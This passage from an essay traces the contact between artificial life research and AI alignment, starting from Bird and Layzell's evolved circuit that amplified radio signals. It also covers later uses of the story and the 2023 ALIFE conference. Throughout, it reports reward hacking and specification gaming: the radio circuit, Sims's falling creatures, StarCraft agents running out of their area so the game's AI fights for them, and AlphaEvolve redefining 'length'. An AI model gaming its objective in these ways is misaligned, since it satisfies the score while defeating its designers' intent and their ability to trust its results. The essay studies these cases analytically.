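where *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and *k* is a constant. The second part is largest when the output stays exactly on target. A circuit with a frequency of 60 Hz or less scored only *a*.

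Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial.

Bird and Layzell considered this a success, because they wanted to know how new senses evolve. A physical circuit can evolve a sense that nobody thought of, but a simulation can't, because the programmer decides in advance which features of the environment can affect a sensor. They called devices that develop such senses "epistemically autonomous" and knew of only one earlier example, an electrochemical device from the 1950s that Gordon Pask trained to tell two tones apart. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*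 (2003), they and two colleagues presented both devices as a step towards interactive artworks that could behave in new ways.

### What safety researchers used it to show

Bostrom retold the story in *Superintelligence* while discussing "tool AI", which would carry out requests without having goals of its own. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* calls the retelling a passing reference. Bostrom used the radio as one example of a search that meets the stated criterion in a way its user didn't expect. A reader in the online discussion *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs* summarised his broader argument as saying that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. The radio supports the point about unexpected solutions but not the broader argument, because Layzell's algorithm could only set switches on one board.

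*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave the story a more prominent place, at the opening of its main technical section. The paper was a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. Soares and Fallenstein use the radio to argue that a search in the real world can use resources that a simplified model leaves out. Designers of very capable systems therefore need not only good test results but also a formal understanding of why the system should work elsewhere. Bird and Layzell had made the same observation about simulations, but they welcomed the use of such resources, which worried Soares and Fallenstein.

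Bird and Layzell's paper contains better evidence for this argument than the radio, which was exposed by one more test, with an oscilloscope. Some of the true oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change a circuit's frequency by as much as 30%. These circuits did what Layzell wanted, but they depended on conditions that nobody had thought to test.

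Dario Amodei and colleagues used the radio as an example of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), alongside an imaginary cleaning robot much like Kiefer's. This use fits the experiment best, because the score did reward something other than oscillation. But they mention only a timekeeping circuit that "instead developed into a radio" and leave out the ten runs that worked. They suggest that reward hacking may be a deep and general problem because it turns up in so many areas. The radio shows that reward hacking can happen, but not how often, and Bird and Layzell don't say how many of their circuits were radios.

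### From anecdotes to a list of failures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, is a fact-checked collection of many stories like this from researchers who evolved programs and simulated creatures. In a well-known case from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that moved quickly, but some grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Such stories rarely appeared in scientific papers, they explain, because researchers fixed the bug and moved on. Lehman and colleagues wanted to show natural scientists how lifelike digital evolution could be.

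Krakovna used the same kind of story as evidence of a safety problem. In 2018 she began a public list of examples of "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies its stated objective without producing the intended result. She drew on several existing collections, including Lehman's. The list includes Sims's falling creatures and the radio.

In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), Lehman borrowed in the other direction, applying safety researchers' categories to his own field. He reported that nearly everyone who worked with evolutionary algorithms had encountered reward hacking, and that they usually changed the fitness function and tried again. In a simulation, this may require little more than time.

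Lehman and Krakovna later worked together on a sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Its 26 cases from across machine learning include a retelling of the radio story. In another case, agents that were supposed to learn to command troops in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and did the fighting. In a third, a humanoid robot learned to slide along on its hips with its feet in the air. The earlier collection had a similar case, in which a six-legged robot turned upside down and moved without using its feet.

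Dharna and colleagues see such parallels as evidence that this kind of behaviour is the norm. A collection of surprising cases can't establish that, because people don't submit the runs where nothing surprising happened. Better evidence comes from people who use these systems regularly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacking as a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites the programs. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant. A second AI agent checked experiments for common loopholes before they started, but new ones still appeared during the runs.

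### Concepts with and without a citation

Alignment research also borrowed some concepts from artificial life. Amodei and colleagues cite empowerment and consider penalising it, to keep robots out of positions where they could easily do damage. They explain that the simplest version of this penalty would fail, because a button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, and a robot might smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Abel and colleagues started from the 2009 definition of agency when they argued that agency depends on a frame.

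In other cases, alignment researchers asked similar questions but started from work outside artificial life. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to formalise the problem that an embedded agent faces in learning about its environment. They started from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction and Marcus Hutter's extension of it to agents that act, although both theories treat the agent as separate from its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant continued this work in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Orseau and colleagues based their distinction between agents and devices on Dennett's stances. Krakovna and Kumar wrote their Game of Life definitions without mentioning Beer.

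*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This only partly resembles the adaptivity in the enactive definition, because an enactive agent adapts to stay in existence. A program that learns to win at chess could meet the 2022 definition even if its existence didn't depend on winning.

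Andrew Critch's "Boundaries" posts, which began in 2022, are harder to trace to artificial life. His examples include cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders. He divides the world into a system's inside (its "viscera"), its environment, and the boundary between them. The active part of the boundary carries influence outwards and the passive part carries it inwards. The inside and the environment affect each other only through the boundary, at least approximately. Statisticians call this kind of separation a Markov blanket.

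Maturana and Varela also took the cell as their main example, but anyone writing about natural boundaries is likely to think of a cell membrane. Autopoiesis requires a system to make its own boundary, whereas a Markov blanket doesn't have to be made by the system it surrounds. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that Critch's idea came from theirs.

The evidence of contact is clearer in the opposite direction. In his note on gliders, Biehl asks how they relate to boundaries. His symbols for internal states, actions, percepts and environment (*V*, *A*, *P* and *E*) match Critch's for the viscera, the two parts of the boundary and the environment. A fixed blanket has the same problem he found with gliders, whose boundaries move.

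### The 2023 conference

The most deliberate attempt to bring the two fields together was at ALIFE 2023, the main artificial life conference, held in Sapporo, Japan, that July. Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex and Rory Greig of DeepMind organised a special session for papers and a workshop. Greig wrote in the workshop announcement that the fields overlapped most on autonomy, agency and goal-directedness.

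The call for papers in ALIFE 2023's *Special Sessions* (2023) required every submission to have some link to both artificial life and AI safety, and particularly encouraged AI safety researchers who might not otherwise have considered the conference. The suggested topics from artificial life included autopoiesis, embodiment and thermodynamics. Those from AI safety included embedded agency, selection theorems, and "digital neuroscience", meaning attempts to understand how trained or evolved agents work inside. The organisers offered $500 for the best presentation.

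The session had four talks and two posters. ALIFE 2023's *Preface* (2023) reports that the conference accepted 142 contributions. The talks were about whether ChatGPT is really disembodied, trust between humans and robots, faults in robot swarms, and free will and algorithms. One poster was about agents with multiple objectives, and the other, by Nora Ammann and Clem von Stengel, was about planning. None of the titles mentions embedded agency or selection theorems.

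Some of the most relevant work was in the conference's general programme, including Horibe and colleagues' perturbation tests on Particle Lenia, a paper on viability by McShaffrey and Beer, and a poster by Biehl and Virgo called "Bayesian ghosts in a machine?". The fields therefore had more in common than the small size of the special session suggests.

The workshop, "Values in the machine" (listed in ALIFE 2023's *Workshops*, 2023), was meant to introduce alignment concepts to artificial life researchers. John Wentworth gave a talk there of about 20 minutes. He said its goal was to "nerd-snipe" the audience, or give them problems too interesting to ignore, so that they would work on questions of agency that matter for alignment. One listener later wrote that the audience had been more engaged than expected. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone went on to work on the problems.

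Emily Dardaman (2023), in *Controlling creations*, was more critical of the conference as a whole. She wrote that researchers were trying to give their creations agency and autonomy but weren't talking much about how to stop them from going badly wrong. The worry was an old one in the field, and she quotes a warning from its 1991 proceedings that artificial organisms could become "the ugliest terrestrial disaster or the most beautiful creation of humanity".

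### Why there was so little contact

One reason is that researchers in the two fields had different goals. Safety researchers see a warning in the kind of unexpected solution that artificial life researchers often count as a discovery. Artificial life researchers could usually fix a bad fitness function and run the experiment again. Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with systems whose first serious mistake might be catastrophic, so they wanted a theory before anyone built such a system. A working simulation that showed something was possible would not have been enough for them.

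Differences in vocabulary also made it harder for each field to find the other's work. "Epistemic autonomy" and "reward hacking" can describe the same circuit, but a search for one term would be unlikely to find papers about the other. Many artificial life researchers may also have thought that modern AI had little to do with their subject. In the 2023 proceedings, the editors described current AI models as "incredible but still, we believe, empty shells".

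Alignment research arguably lost little from this. It has plenty of examples of reward hacking from its own systems and no longer needs the radio example. Other problems on MIRI's agenda, such as how to reason reliably about an agent more intelligent than oneself, have no obvious counterpart in artificial life. Most practical safety work concerns systems whose inputs and outputs are already known, so researchers don't have to identify the agent first.

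The loss was probably greatest for the few people trying to define agents from scratch. Beer's test of the glider would have given Krakovna and Kumar a ready-made set of contexts and outcomes. They would still have needed a way to compare the sizes of a target and its basin, because Beer had no target in mind.
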